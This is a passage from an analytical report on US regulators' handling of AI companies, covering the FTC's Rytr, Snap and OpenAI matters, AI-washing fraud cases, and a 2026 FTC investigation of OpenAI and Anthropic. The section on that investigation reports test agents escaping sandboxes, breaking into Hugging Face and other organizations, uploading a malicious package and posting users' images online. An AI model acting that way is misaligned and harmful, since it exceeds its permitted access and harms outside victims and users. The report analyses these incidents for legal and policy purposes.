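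*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) traced the "means and instrumentalities" theory to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a company that falsely labeled its clothing as wool. Ferguson accepted that the FTC could act against suppliers of misleading sales material, or of products that were inherently deceptive or had no honest use. But customers could also use Rytr's tool to draft honest reviews. When a product has both honest and dishonest uses, he argued, the FTC has to show that the seller knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would break the law. Otherwise, it could sue the makers of pencils and word processors. The FTC had not identified any fake review that someone had written with Rytr and published.

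Ferguson was right about the complaint as the FTC had written it, but he was less convincing in suggesting that the facts supported no case. Someone who generates thousands of reviews has probably not tried thousands of products, and Rytr's records showed customers generating that many. The FTC could have argued, but did not, that Rytr therefore had reason to know what some customers were doing.

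No court tested the theory, because Rytr settled. Holyoak objected partly for this reason, writing in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) that the Commission should not use settlements to advance claims that a court would be highly unlikely to accept. SIIA, a software industry association, also objected in its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024), warning of a chilling effect on the whole AI industry.

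On December 22, 2025, Ferguson and Meador canceled the order against Rytr. They wrote in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the complaint had not described a violation of Section 5, so the order protected nobody. They concluded that, because it had no benefit, it unduly burdened AI innovation, contrary to the AI Action Plan and an earlier executive order. Rytr agreed to the cancellation and waived its right to a 30-day response, so the FTC could act in a single step without having to hear from anyone who wanted to keep the order.

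This was the FTC's first action to carry out the Action Plan's instruction to review old orders, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The White House clearly affected the timing, since the plan prompted the review. Its influence on the reasoning is harder to see, because the commissioners based their finding of an undue burden on their legal finding, which closely followed a dissent Ferguson wrote while Biden was President. Ferguson would probably have voted to cancel the order without any instruction, but the agency might not have reopened a settlement with such a small company.

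Trump's firing of the Democratic commissioners may have mattered more than his instruction. Holyoak had left the FTC by December 2025, so if Slaughter and Bedoya had still been in office and had voted as they did in 2024, the Commission would have split two to two and the order would have stayed in force. Trump could have avoided a tie by filling Holyoak's seat with another Republican, or Ferguson could have called the vote before Holyoak left. The power to fire commissioners therefore made the cancellation easier, but a President without it could have achieved the same result.

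### Snap's My AI

Snap runs Snapchat, a messaging app that is popular with teenagers and includes a chatbot called My AI. The FTC had placed Snap under a consent order in 2014, and FTC staff began looking into the chatbot while checking whether Snap was complying with the order.

On January 16, 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, the FTC announced that it had referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot, My AI, to the Justice Department, which has the first right to bring cases for civil penalties. *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025) alleged "risks and harms to young users" but did not describe them. The FTC normally keeps such referrals secret until someone files a lawsuit, but its Democratic majority decided that disclosure was in the public interest.

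The three Democrats voted for the referral, and the FTC recorded both Republicans as absent. In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025), Ferguson called the closed meeting "farcical", said the complaint misread Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment, and promised a fuller explanation if the Justice Department filed it. In a separate dissent about the meeting, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he accused the outgoing administration of forcing through an unpopular agenda in its final hours.

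Snap disputed the case too, saying that the FTC had identified no tangible harm and had ignored the company's safety efforts, and that it looked forward to working with the new administration on AI policy, according to PYMNTS's *Divided FTC Refers Complaint Against Snap’s AI Chatbot to Justice Department*.

Neither the Justice Department nor the FTC has publicly filed the complaint, and its text is still confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the case was weak or the new administration just did not want it. Ferguson's constitutional objection might be good if the FTC wanted to punish Snap for what the chatbot said, but it would be much weaker if Snap had misled parents about the chatbot's safety or broken the terms of the 2014 order.

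The President's long-standing control of the Justice Department and the usual turnover at the FTC were enough to end the Snap case without the power to fire commissioners. The Justice Department's 45 days to take a penalty case would have ended around March 2, 2025. By then Khan had left, and the Commission had two Democrats and two Republicans. If the department declined the case, Ferguson and Holyoak could have stopped the FTC from filing it by voting no, since a tie is not enough. Trump fired Slaughter and Bedoya about two weeks after that deadline.

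### The 2023 investigation of OpenAI

The FTC's first known investigation of a frontier developer became public through a leak. On July 13, 2023, The Washington Post published a redacted copy of a civil investigative demand (CID) that the FTC had sent to OpenAI in a nonpublic investigation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI*. The FTC was investigating whether OpenAI had harmed consumers through lax data security or false statements about people.

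The demand was 20 pages long and contained 49 requests, most with several parts. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* summarized what the FTC asked for:

- every advertisement or public statement about what OpenAI's products could do and how accurate they were, and any research on how well consumers understood them;
- the data OpenAI used to train its models, and its process for assessing risks before releasing one;
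- its efforts to stop the models from making false or disparaging statements about real people;
- details of a bug that had let ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats and some payment information;
- every known prompt injection attack, in which someone hides instructions in text to make a model misbehave.

Some of these questions fit established FTC law much better than others. The agency had brought cases over false advertising and poor data security for decades, and OpenAI had itself reported the bug. False statements about individuals were harder to fit under Section 5, because a person ChatGPT defames is often not a customer, and OpenAI had warned users that the system made mistakes. The agency had also asked about "disinformation", but a document on the Senate Commerce Committee's website argued that Congress had never authorized the FTC to pursue speech-related harms of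 that kind.

The FTC has never announced a result. In January 2025, it published a list of its work on AI since June 2021, including even blog posts and panel discussions (FTC, 2025). OpenAI appears in the list only as a subject of the FTC's study of partnerships.

Khan remained in charge, with a Democratic majority, for eighteen months after the leak, so the Republican commissioners could not have outvoted her if she had wanted to sue or settle. The staff may have needed longer, found too little, or concluded that the theory was too risky to take to court. After January 2025, the Trump administration may have closed the investigation, and the Action Plan gave the FTC a reason to review it. The investigation may also have stayed open and become part of the one the agency confirmed in September 2026. The political background is known only for the early part of the silence, when the President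 could not fire commissioners at will.

### The studies of AI partnerships and companion chatbots

In January 2024, the FTC sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to study Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investments in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's in Anthropic. It asked for the agreements, the reasons behind them, and any rights they gave an investor over the developer's decisions. FTC staff published a report a year later, in the last days of Khan's leadership. Ferguson and Holyoak agreed with part of it and dissented from the rest. The FTC has not announced a case based on the study.

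The FTC began its study of companion chatbots under Ferguson in September 2025. These chatbots imitate a friend or partner, and some children and teenagers form close attachments to them. A month earlier, the parents of a California high school student had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated their son and helped him plan his suicide.

The FTC sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI for a study of their chatbots. It asked how the companies earned money from user engagement, approved chatbot characters, tested for harm before and after release, enforced age limits, and used information from private conversations. They had 45 days to answer. Ferguson said that protecting children online was "a top priority for the Trump-Vance FTC", and so was encouraging innovation. The three commissioners then in office, all Republicans, voted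 unanimously for the study.

By early December 2026, fifteen months later, the FTC had neither published a report nor announced a case from the study. That delay means little by itself, because the FTC usually publishes a report after such a study but can take years to do so, as Claims Journal (2025) pointed out. The FTC's study of social media and video services took almost four years, from December 2020 to September 2024.

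Ferguson's support for this study is compatible with his opposition to the Snap complaint, because a study doesn't commit the FTC to further action, and questions about product testing raise fewer free speech problems than a lawsuit over what a chatbot said. His support does show that he was willing to question seven companies, several of them very large, about harm to children, but it is still unknown whether he would sue one of them.

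### Cases since January 2025

Under Trump, the FTC finished most of the fraud cases it had inherited and brought similar ones. FBA Machine had guaranteed income from online stores and, according to the FTC, defrauded customers of more than $15 million. The company and its owner accepted a permanent ban on selling business opportunities and a $15.7 million judgment, part of which the FTC suspended because they could not pay. The owners of Ascend Ecom and Ecommerce Empire Builders accepted similar bans. Customers of the two businesses had lost more than $35 million, according to an August 2025 update to *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes* (Werner, 2024).

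In March 2025, the FTC sued Click Profit, which had sold online stores for tens of thousands of dollars each and claimed to use AI to make them profitable. A federal court temporarily halted the business. In January 2026, the agency settled with Growth Cave, whose business and credit repair schemes had cost customers nearly $50 million, according to Everything-PR. Growth Cave had advertised "AI software" as part of the package. AI is mainly a sales pitch in such schemes, and the FTC would have had much the same case if the sellers had promised ordinary software.

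Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and said it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained mainly on academic writing. Workado advertised 98 percent accuracy, but the tool scored 53 percent in independent tests on general text, little better than chance. The order, which became final in August 2025, requires Workado to have evidence for any future claims but does not require it to pay anything.

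Air AI sold conversational AI and licenses to resell it, and promised buyers large earnings and refunds. In a March 2026 settlement, the company and its owners accepted an $18 million judgment and a ban on selling business opportunities. The FTC suspended all but $50,000 of the judgment because the defendants could not pay. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) gives the $18 million figure but does not mention the suspension.

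A recent FTC case concerned Cox Media Group and two small marketing firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, which told advertisers that an AI service called "Active Listening" could overhear people's conversations through smart devices and target ads at them. According to the FTC, the service did not listen to conversations, and the firms were reselling, at a large markup, email lists they had bought from data brokers. Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the others $25,000 each, which the FTC will use to compensate Cox's customers. The FTC (2026) made the orders final in August. They will last the usual 20 years, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*.

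The FTC also charged MindSift and 1010 Digital Works with supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, the theory it had rejected in Rytr five months earlier. The two decisions may be consistent, because the firms had given Cox misleading sales material, and Ferguson had treated supplying such material as a proper use of the theory in his 2024 dissent. Under his approach, an AI developer could still be liable for a customer's fraud if it supplied the false claims itself or had reason to know about the fraud.

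### Which kinds of case survived

The FTC's enforcement against false product claims continued almost unchanged after control of the Commission changed. When the FTC canceled the Rytr order, it cited its order against DoNotPay as an example of proper enforcement. Khan's Commission had brought both cases, and Ferguson had supported the DoNotPay case from the start. In his Rytr dissent, he wrote that the law should punish people who lie with AI "no differently than if they use quill and parchment". DiResta calls this a "dual approach", with less enforcement against AI technology itself and continued enforcement against deception.

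The FTC probably opened its investigations of IntelliVision, Snap, OpenAI and Rytr within months of one another, since their file numbers all fall between 232-3023 and 232-3052, but only the IntelliVision case led to a lasting order. That case was a straightforward dispute about advertising. IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, had claimed that its product was free of racial and gender bias. The FTC charged it with making a false or unsupported claim, and the order became final. The Snap case ended in a referral without a public lawsuit, the OpenAI case produced no public result, and the FTC canceled its order against Rytr.

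Harm to children is harder to classify. In 2024, the FTC under Khan obtained an order banning NGL Labs from offering its anonymous messaging app to anyone under 18, but in that case the FTC could rely on NGL's false claim that its AI filtered out cyberbullying. The Snap complaint apparently depended more on the chatbot's effects on young users. Under Ferguson, the FTC has studied such effects but has not brought a case over them.

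Cases about how an AI system works were rare even before Trump returned to office. The clearest example is the FTC's 2023 order banning the drugstore chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid used the technology but had not developed it. The FTC has never publicly accused a frontier developer of breaking the law through the design of a general-purpose model, so there is no such case for a new President to drop.

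The evidence about presidential control is therefore very thin. Commissioners of both parties supported the fraud cases, so the survival of those cases reveals little. Only two of the enforcement matters in the table, Rytr and Snap, clearly divided the commissioners by party, and both went the way the Republicans wanted. Almost all of the decisions also came before the Slaughter ruling in June 2026. The only later one in the table is the final approval of the Cox orders, which concern a fake listening service that a President is unlikely to care much about.

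### Other explanations

Ferguson's own opinions explain both contested outcomes at least as well as White House orders do. He opposed the Rytr and Snap cases before Trump took office and gave detailed legal reasons in one of them. But his Rytr dissent was already public when Trump chose him as chairman. A President who picks officials who share his views has less need to direct them, and Presidents could do this long before they could fire commissioners at will.

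Weak legal theories probably explain much of what happened to Rytr. Even a Democratic Commission might have lost that case in court, because it had no evidence of a published fake review. But the Commission could have responded to that weakness by narrowing the order, for example to a duty to investigate customers who generated thousands of reviews. Ferguson and Meador instead canceled the whole order, and their stated concern for AI innovation suggests that policy influenced the remedy. The strength of the legal theory against Snap is unknown because the complaint is secret. The OpenAI case may have combined weak defamation claims with stronger data security claims, which makes the lack of even a small settlement more puzzling.

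Staff cuts are a weaker explanation for the contested cases. Ferguson told a House committee in May 2025 that he planned to reduce the FTC to about 1,100 employees, from about 1,300 when Trump took office. A smaller agency would prefer simple fraud cases to long technical investigations of companies with large legal teams, so the cuts could have slowed the OpenAI investigation or the chatbot study. They cannot explain why the FTC spent staff time canceling the Rytr order, which required little work to leave in place. They also do not explain the Snap case, because the staff had already finished investigating and the Commission had approved a complaint.

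## The 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC's 2023 investigation of OpenAI was mainly about what ChatGPT told people and how the company handled their data. The investigation the agency opened in 2026 covers some of the same issues, and also AI agents that broke into other organizations' computers during testing by their developers. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, for instance by writing and running code. Developers want to know how well a model can hack before they release it, and they are supposed to test this in a sandbox, a closed environment with no route to real systems.

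### The incidents

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). More than 1,000 agents took part in the attack, and they had already probed the platform in May (Constantin, 2026, *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*).

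In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on outside websites at least 53 times, a matter closer to the FTC's usual work. The agents took the images from OpenAI's training data, which includes prompts from consumers who have not opted out, according to *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI's agents also downloaded nonpublic data from Australia's health statistics agency.

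Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models between July 30 and September 9. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly by discounting signs that the systems were real, but found no attempt to hide what they had done.

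Walker reported that by late September the two companies and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of potential security incidents. It is unknown how many were real break-ins.

### From a private inquiry to demands for testimony

Government officials have given accounts of when the investigation began that are hard to reconcile. A spokesperson said the agency opened it in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior FTC official told the New York Post that Ferguson had begun it "a few weeks ago", but also that he had begun it before the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI had disclosed ten weeks earlier. The official who spoke to Reuters was vaguer, saying that Ferguson already had concerns about the companies and that the attack made them more urgent, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe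 into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

The date the investigation opened matters for judging the FTC's motives. If Ferguson opened it before July 21, he must have had a reason other than the attack, unless he had learned of the attack privately.

The New York Post first reported the investigation on September 30, citing administration officials, and the FTC confirmed it the same day. The agency usually keeps its inquiries secret, so confirming this one put pressure on the companies before they had received any formal demand.

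The day before, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Google's Sundar Pichai had signed the voluntary safety accord at the White House. Trump compared it to a constitution, but Walker noted that the companies had agreed to rules much like those they already followed. Trump signed an executive order the same day making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026).

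On October 14, the FTC sent both companies the CIDs on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. According to a person familiar with the matter cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), each CID was more than twice as long as the 2023 demand to OpenAI, and the agency planned to send more to outside AI organizations later.

The demands for testimony followed on October 26. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had sent them to Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had also received them, without naming them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). That day, Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors before one of the largest initial public offerings in history.

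If either company waited until the early November deadline to petition against its CID, the commissioners would have until about December 13 to rule. The FTC had not announced a complaint or settlement by early December.

### Why the FTC is interested in METR

The FTC also plans to seek information from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR helped OpenAI investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic hired METR to review Anthropic's own incidents. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) lists METR alongside the developers as a subject of the investigation.

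METR is more likely to be a witness than a target. The FTC may send a civil investigative demand to anyone who holds relevant evidence, but the FTC Act generally covers only corporations that operate for their own profit or their members' profit. METR's records could be valuable because they come from people who examined the incidents but did not build the models. They might show what a developer knew on a given date, which is hard to establish from documents that the developer's lawyers have reviewed.

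The FTC's interest in METR may also make developers more guarded with evaluators. A developer that expects an evaluator's notes to reach the FTC may let the evaluator see less, or have its lawyers oversee the work in the hope of keeping the results confidential.

### What Ferguson and Trump have said

In late September, Ferguson suggested that developers should be liable for any harm if they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test that ends in a hack. His suggestion comes closer to prejudging a case than the task force's general warning in October, because only a few companies fit the description. He also accused AI companies of trying to frighten Americans into supporting rules that would act as a "moat" against smaller competitors. He doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to AI development, according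 to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

Ferguson's suspicion about lobbying would be a weak basis for a consumer protection case. The First Amendment protects efforts to influence the government, even selfish ones, and a company that exaggerates AI's dangers to Congress is not selling anything. His two complaints are also hard to reconcile, since the FTC would have to prove that the tests were dangerous while its chairman accuses the industry of stirring up panic.

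BNN Bloomberg reported that Trump has repeatedly called fears about AI a hoax but has also said that the government can use existing laws against AI companies for any harm they cause. Ferguson can therefore investigate without contradicting the President, but it is unclear from these remarks whether Trump would support a lawsuit.

### Did the companies mislead consumers?

The privacy claim against OpenAI is probably the FTC's best. ChatGPT users who leave the training setting on allow OpenAI to learn from their prompts, but few would expect an agent to post their photographs on another website. If OpenAI's privacy policy or settings implied that the images would stay under its control, the FTC could bring a conventional case about a specific promise. The FTC could do so even though the agents were unreleased, because consumers had supplied the images through a product already on the market.

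OpenAI could reply that it promised reasonable care and never guaranteed against leaks. It could also argue that 53 postings is very few for a service with so many users. The second argument is weak, because a deception case does not depend on how many users suffered.

A case based on safety marketing would be harder to prove. General statements about being careful may be puffery, so the FTC would want a factual statement, such as a promise that all dangerous tests run without internet access. It would then have to show that the statement was likely to affect customers' decisions. Nobody had bought the unreleased models, and a person who uses a chatbot to plan meals may not care how the developer tests a different system.

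Business customers are more likely to care, because a company that lets a coding agent work inside its network needs to know whether the agent will respect limits. If a developer advertised that its agent would respect limits, while its tests showed similar models ignoring them, the FTC could argue that the developer had hidden an important fact. The FTC would need to connect the test model to the product on sale, for instance by showing that both had the same fault. The FTC can protect businesses as consumers. The Cox Media Group orders, for example, will compensate advertisers.

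Anthropic may be more exposed than OpenAI to such a claim because it has long presented itself as unusually concerned with safety. But it also publishes accounts of its models' failures, which would make it harder for the FTC to show that the company had not warned customers. For both companies, investigators would want to compare the date of each incident with the date of its disclosure and with what salespeople told customers in between.

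The September accord could help the FTC in later cases. The agency holds that it can punish a company for breaking a public promise to follow a voluntary code. In 2011, for example, it charged Google with falsely claiming to follow a US-EU privacy framework. A signer that broke a clear promise in the accord could face a similar charge, but the accord cannot support a case over break-ins that happened before anyone signed it.

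### Did the tests cause unfair injury?

An unfairness case would suit the break-ins better, since the FTC would not need to prove that there was a false statement or a released product. But the FTC would have to satisfy all three parts of the unfairness test.

The first difficulty, that Hugging Face was not buying anything from the agents that attacked it, is less serious than it looks. In FTC v. Neovi (2010), a federal appeals court upheld an unfairness ruling against a company whose website let people create checks without proving that they controlled the bank account. Many of the victims had never dealt with the company, and the court held it responsible even though outsiders had committed the fraud. OpenAI and Anthropic were running the agents themselves, so the link between their conduct and the harm is more direct.

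Proving a large injury to consumers may be harder. The FTC would need evidence of the harm the break-ins caused, such as repair costs, lost service or stolen information, and of how much of it fell on individuals or small businesses. A large organization's expense in securing its servers would be less persuasive. The leaked photographs involve ordinary people, but unless the images led to fraud or harassment, the FTC would rely mostly on a loss of privacy, which courts accept less readily than a loss of money.

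The FTC should find it easy to prove that the victims could not have avoided the harm. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. OpenAI might argue that ChatGPT users could have switched off training, but people can reasonably avoid a risk only if they have reason to expect it.

The developers would argue that the benefits outweigh the harm because testing models for hacking ability protects the public. They would be right about the testing, but the FTC could challenge the narrower practice of running such tests without reliably cutting off internet access. Checking a network setting takes little effort compared with the harm of a break-in, so Anthropic's configuration mistake looks much like the lapses in the FTC's older data security cases. OpenAI would have a better defense if its agents escaped a well-built sandbox in a way its engineers could not have foreseen, though each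 later escape would weaken that defense.

Ferguson's Rytr dissent concerned a seller's responsibility for what its customers did. It does not rule out this investigation, because OpenAI and Anthropic ran the tests themselves.

Two other appeals court decisions limit what the FTC could obtain. In FTC v. Shire ViroPharma (2019), a court dismissed a suit against a drug company because the conduct had ended years earlier, and Section 13(b) covers only a company that is violating the law or is about to. If OpenAI and Anthropic have repaired their sandboxes, the FTC would have to show that the problem is likely to return, or use its in-house process. In LabMD v. FTC (2018), a court threw out an order that required a medical laboratory to run a reasonable security program but did not specify what the laboratory had to do. An order that required only that a developer test its models safely would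 have the same defect.

Section 5 also gives the FTC less power to hold OpenAI liable than Ferguson has suggested. The FTC could not easily meet the conditions for making OpenAI pay consumer redress to Hugging Face, so compensation is more likely to come through private lawsuits. A public interest law group had already sued OpenAI over the breach when the FTC confirmed its investigation.

### How the investigation could end

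| Ending | What outsiders would see | What would bind the company afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | Perhaps nothing, or a brief announcement by the company | Nothing |
| Consent order | A complaint, the terms of the order and a period for public comment | The order, with penalties for breaking it |
| Lawsuit | A complaint, then months or years of filings and hearings | A court or FTC order, if the agency wins |
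| Commitments through the White House | A new pledge or announcement, with no complaint | Mainly the threat of a deception case if the company breaks a public promise |

The investigation of Anthropic would be harder to close quietly than most. In its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models. Once its shares trade, investors will expect to hear the outcome, and Anthropic would have every reason to announce a favorable one. A privately held company can stay quiet, as OpenAI has about the result of the 2023 investigation.

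Short of a trial, outsiders would learn the most about the FTC's reasoning from a consent order. A useful order would set specific duties, such as cutting internet access during hacking tests, logging what agents do and letting an outside assessor check the results. The FTC could also demand that OpenAI delete the images. In 2021 it went further and made the photo app Everalbum destroy models built from users' pictures. A court might find that remedy excessive for a leak that had little to do with how OpenAI trained its main products.

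Settlement terms unrelated to consumers would be a warning sign that the FTC was serving some purpose other than consumer protection. An example would be a company settling a privacy case by promising to change its political lobbying or its rules on military use.

The hardest outcome for the public to recognize would be the FTC dropping its investigation in return for informal commitments. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with the White House in February 2027 to report incidents within a day, and the FTC never mentioned its investigation again, the companies might have escaped a strong case by promising little. FTC staff might equally have found no violation, and the timing might be a coincidence. The public would be unable to tell which had happened.

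Based on the evidence now public, a consent order with OpenAI over privacy would rely least on new interpretations of the law, because the FTC would not need to prove that an unreleased model was unsafe or that Hugging Face was a consumer. A lawsuit over the break-ins would be much riskier for the agency, so commissioners who wanted to act on them would probably prefer a settlement. The public facts point less clearly to a violation by Anthropic, so the FTC seems more likely to close that investigation or accept informal commitments, unless the documents reveal a false claim.

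### A regulator following the evidence

The investigation has a good innocent explanation. The companies had disclosed that their agents broke into real systems, and any consumer protection agency would have wanted to know more. The FTC asked for documents on subjects within its powers. According to Deutscher, it was also adding technology staff for the inquiry, an expense that would make little sense if Ferguson wanted only publicity.

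The targeting of OpenAI also supports this explanation, because the President would have little reason to include the company if he wanted to use the FTC only against his opponents. OpenAI's president, Brockman, signed the accord, and he and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump political fund in 2025.

On this account, presidential control has helped the investigation. Trump said that existing laws apply to AI companies, and a chairman who knows that the President supports him can demand testimony from powerful executives without worrying about losing his job, though Ferguson could have opened the same investigation under the old law.

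### Pressure on a company in other disputes

Anthropic's history with the administration suggests a different explanation. In February 2026, after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon moved to label it a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked those measures in March, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's speech, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a parallel designation.

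On June 12, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. The government was gentler with OpenAI, persuading it to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In October, visa applications submitted by a test model led the Super Intelligence Force to accuse Anthropic of "fraudulent" use of government systems and respond with a reporting mandate for the whole industry.

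The FTC then confirmed only Anthropic's name when it sent the demands for testimony. Curi wrote that this focus appeared to confirm a warning in the S-1 that Anthropic would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. That inference goes too far, because executives at other companies also received demands, so the FTC may have treated OpenAI the same way without announcing it. Lawyers also list every risk they can think of in an S-1, since a company can get into trouble for leaving one out.

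The FTC's choice of what to publicize is more troubling. The clearest known harm to consumers, the leaked photographs, involved OpenAI, but the agency named only Anthropic, on a day when bad news could lower Anthropic's share price. A spokesperson may have just been answering a reporter's question about one company. Even so, an agency that wanted to avoid suspicion would have named every recipient's company or none.

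Both explanations can be true. FTC staff may have good evidence against Anthropic, and Ferguson may be pursuing the company harder because the President dislikes it. A court could then properly rule against Anthropic even though a friendlier company with the same record would have escaped enforcement.

### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

The best test is how the FTC treats developers with similar incidents. CNN reported in August 2026 that Meta had confirmed one of its models hacked another company during a test. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. By late October, the FTC had sent document demands only to OpenAI and Anthropic, although it said more organizations would receive them.

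If Meta and Google receive comparable demands in the next few months, the argument that the FTC is choosing its targets for political reasons will weaken considerably. If they don't, the FTC may still have a good reason for treating them differently. A fair comparison has to account for how much damage each model did, how quickly the developer disclosed it, what the developer had promised, and whether it had warning from an earlier incident. OpenAI's attack involved more than 1,000 agents, so the FTC could reasonably start with OpenAI. It would be harder to justify suing Anthropic over four break-ins while taking no action against Google over its three.

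The text of the CIDs would also help. Questions about sandboxes, customer promises and leaked data belong in a consumer protection case, but questions about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon or the political views of Anthropic's employees do not. If either company petitions the Commission to narrow its CID, the published petition might reveal some of the CID's wording.

The FTC's investigation would also look more like part of a wider campaign if Ferguson opened it between June 12 and July 1, while the Commerce Department was keeping Anthropic's models off the market. An opening memo that discussed both companies and cited specific consumer complaints would suggest otherwise. Congressional committees could ask for that memo and any messages between Ferguson's office and the White House.

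Later events may provide stronger evidence than either document. If Anthropic gave the Pentagon the terms it wants and the FTC dropped its investigation a month later without new evidence, political pressure would be the most natural explanation. If the FTC kept investigating after the quarrel ended, or charged OpenAI over the leaked photographs despite Brockman's donations, that would be good evidence that Ferguson was enforcing the law.

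## The SEC, the EEOC and other agencies with power over AI

The FTC is one of several federal commissions with power over AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors about AI, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) can act against employers whose hiring software discriminates. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) have narrower powers. All four had done some work on AI before Trump returned to office, so their records help show whether the FTC's is typical.

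*Slaughter* changed the written law for these agencies less than for the FTC. Only the CPSC has a for-cause clause in its statute. Members of the other three agencies have fixed terms, but Congress never limited the President's reasons for firing them. Lawyers generally assumed that courts would infer a limit, as the Supreme Court did in *Wiener v. United States* (1958) for a commission that judged war claims. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) lists the EEOC among the agencies whose protections the ruling put in doubt, but the EEOC had only this inferred protection. Paul, Weiss thought that courts might still have to decide which agencies perform core executive functions. The ruling would very likely apply to the SEC, because the SEC makes rules, hears cases and sues companies much as the FTC does.

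### SEC cases over false claims about AI

The SEC's authority over AI comes from general securities law, which forbids false or misleading statements to investors about anything material, meaning anything a reasonable investor would consider important. A firm that exaggerates its AI to raise money, which lawyers call "AI washing", breaks the same law as one that exaggerates its sales.

The first such cases came in March 2024, under the Democratic chairman Gary Gensler. Delphia, an investment adviser, had claimed that its AI could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", and another adviser, Global Predictions, had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The two firms paid $400,000 in total (Carrier Management, 2024). That June, the SEC and federal prosecutors in New York charged Ilit Raz, the founder of a bankrupt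 AI recruitment company, Joonko, with defrauding investors (Global Relay's *SEC and SDNY signal eyes on AI-washing fraud*). Raz had raised at least $21 million.

The cases continued under Trump. In April 2025, the SEC sued Albert Saniger, who had raised more than $42 million for a shopping app, Nate. Saniger told investors that AI completed customers' purchases, but contractors were completing them by hand. A Republican acting chairman led the SEC at the time, and the present chairman, Paul Atkins, took over later that month.

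Under Atkins, the SEC settled with GenesisAI, a Miami company that had raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 small investors for an online marketplace in AI products. The company had projected revenue of up to $250 million by 2024 and claimed to have a waiting list of customers, but the list did not exist and the marketplace was never commercially viable. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) accuses the company and its founder only of negligence, which is easier to prove than intent. The founder agreed to pay about $109,000, or 2 percent of what the company raised.

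Some recent cases have little to do with the technology itself. The SEC accused two shell companies of taking $12.5 million from more than 300 investors through a fake AI trading platform for cryptocurrency (Romero, 2026, *Fake signals, frozen accounts*). It also charged private fund advisers who had raised money for stakes in OpenAI and SpaceX and allegedly spent some of it on themselves, in one case on a strip club bill (Gerut, 2026, *OpenAI, SpaceX investor funds went to strip clubs*, Fortune).

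The SEC abandoned one large project on AI. In 2023, under Gensler, it proposed a rule requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate conflicts of interest if their software for predicting or guiding investors' behavior put the firm's interests ahead of the customer's. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with more than a dozen others. The two Republican commissioners had voted against it in 2023, so they did not need direction from the President to drop it.

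SEC enforcement as a whole has fallen sharply, from 583 actions in the year to September 2024 to 456 the next year and 348 in the year to September 2026, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The SEC's explanation is that it now concentrates on fraud, and that fraud cases can take two years or more to produce results, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The agency has also lost hundreds of enforcement staff in two years, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*. Neither explanation suggests that the SEC has become lenient about AI in particular.

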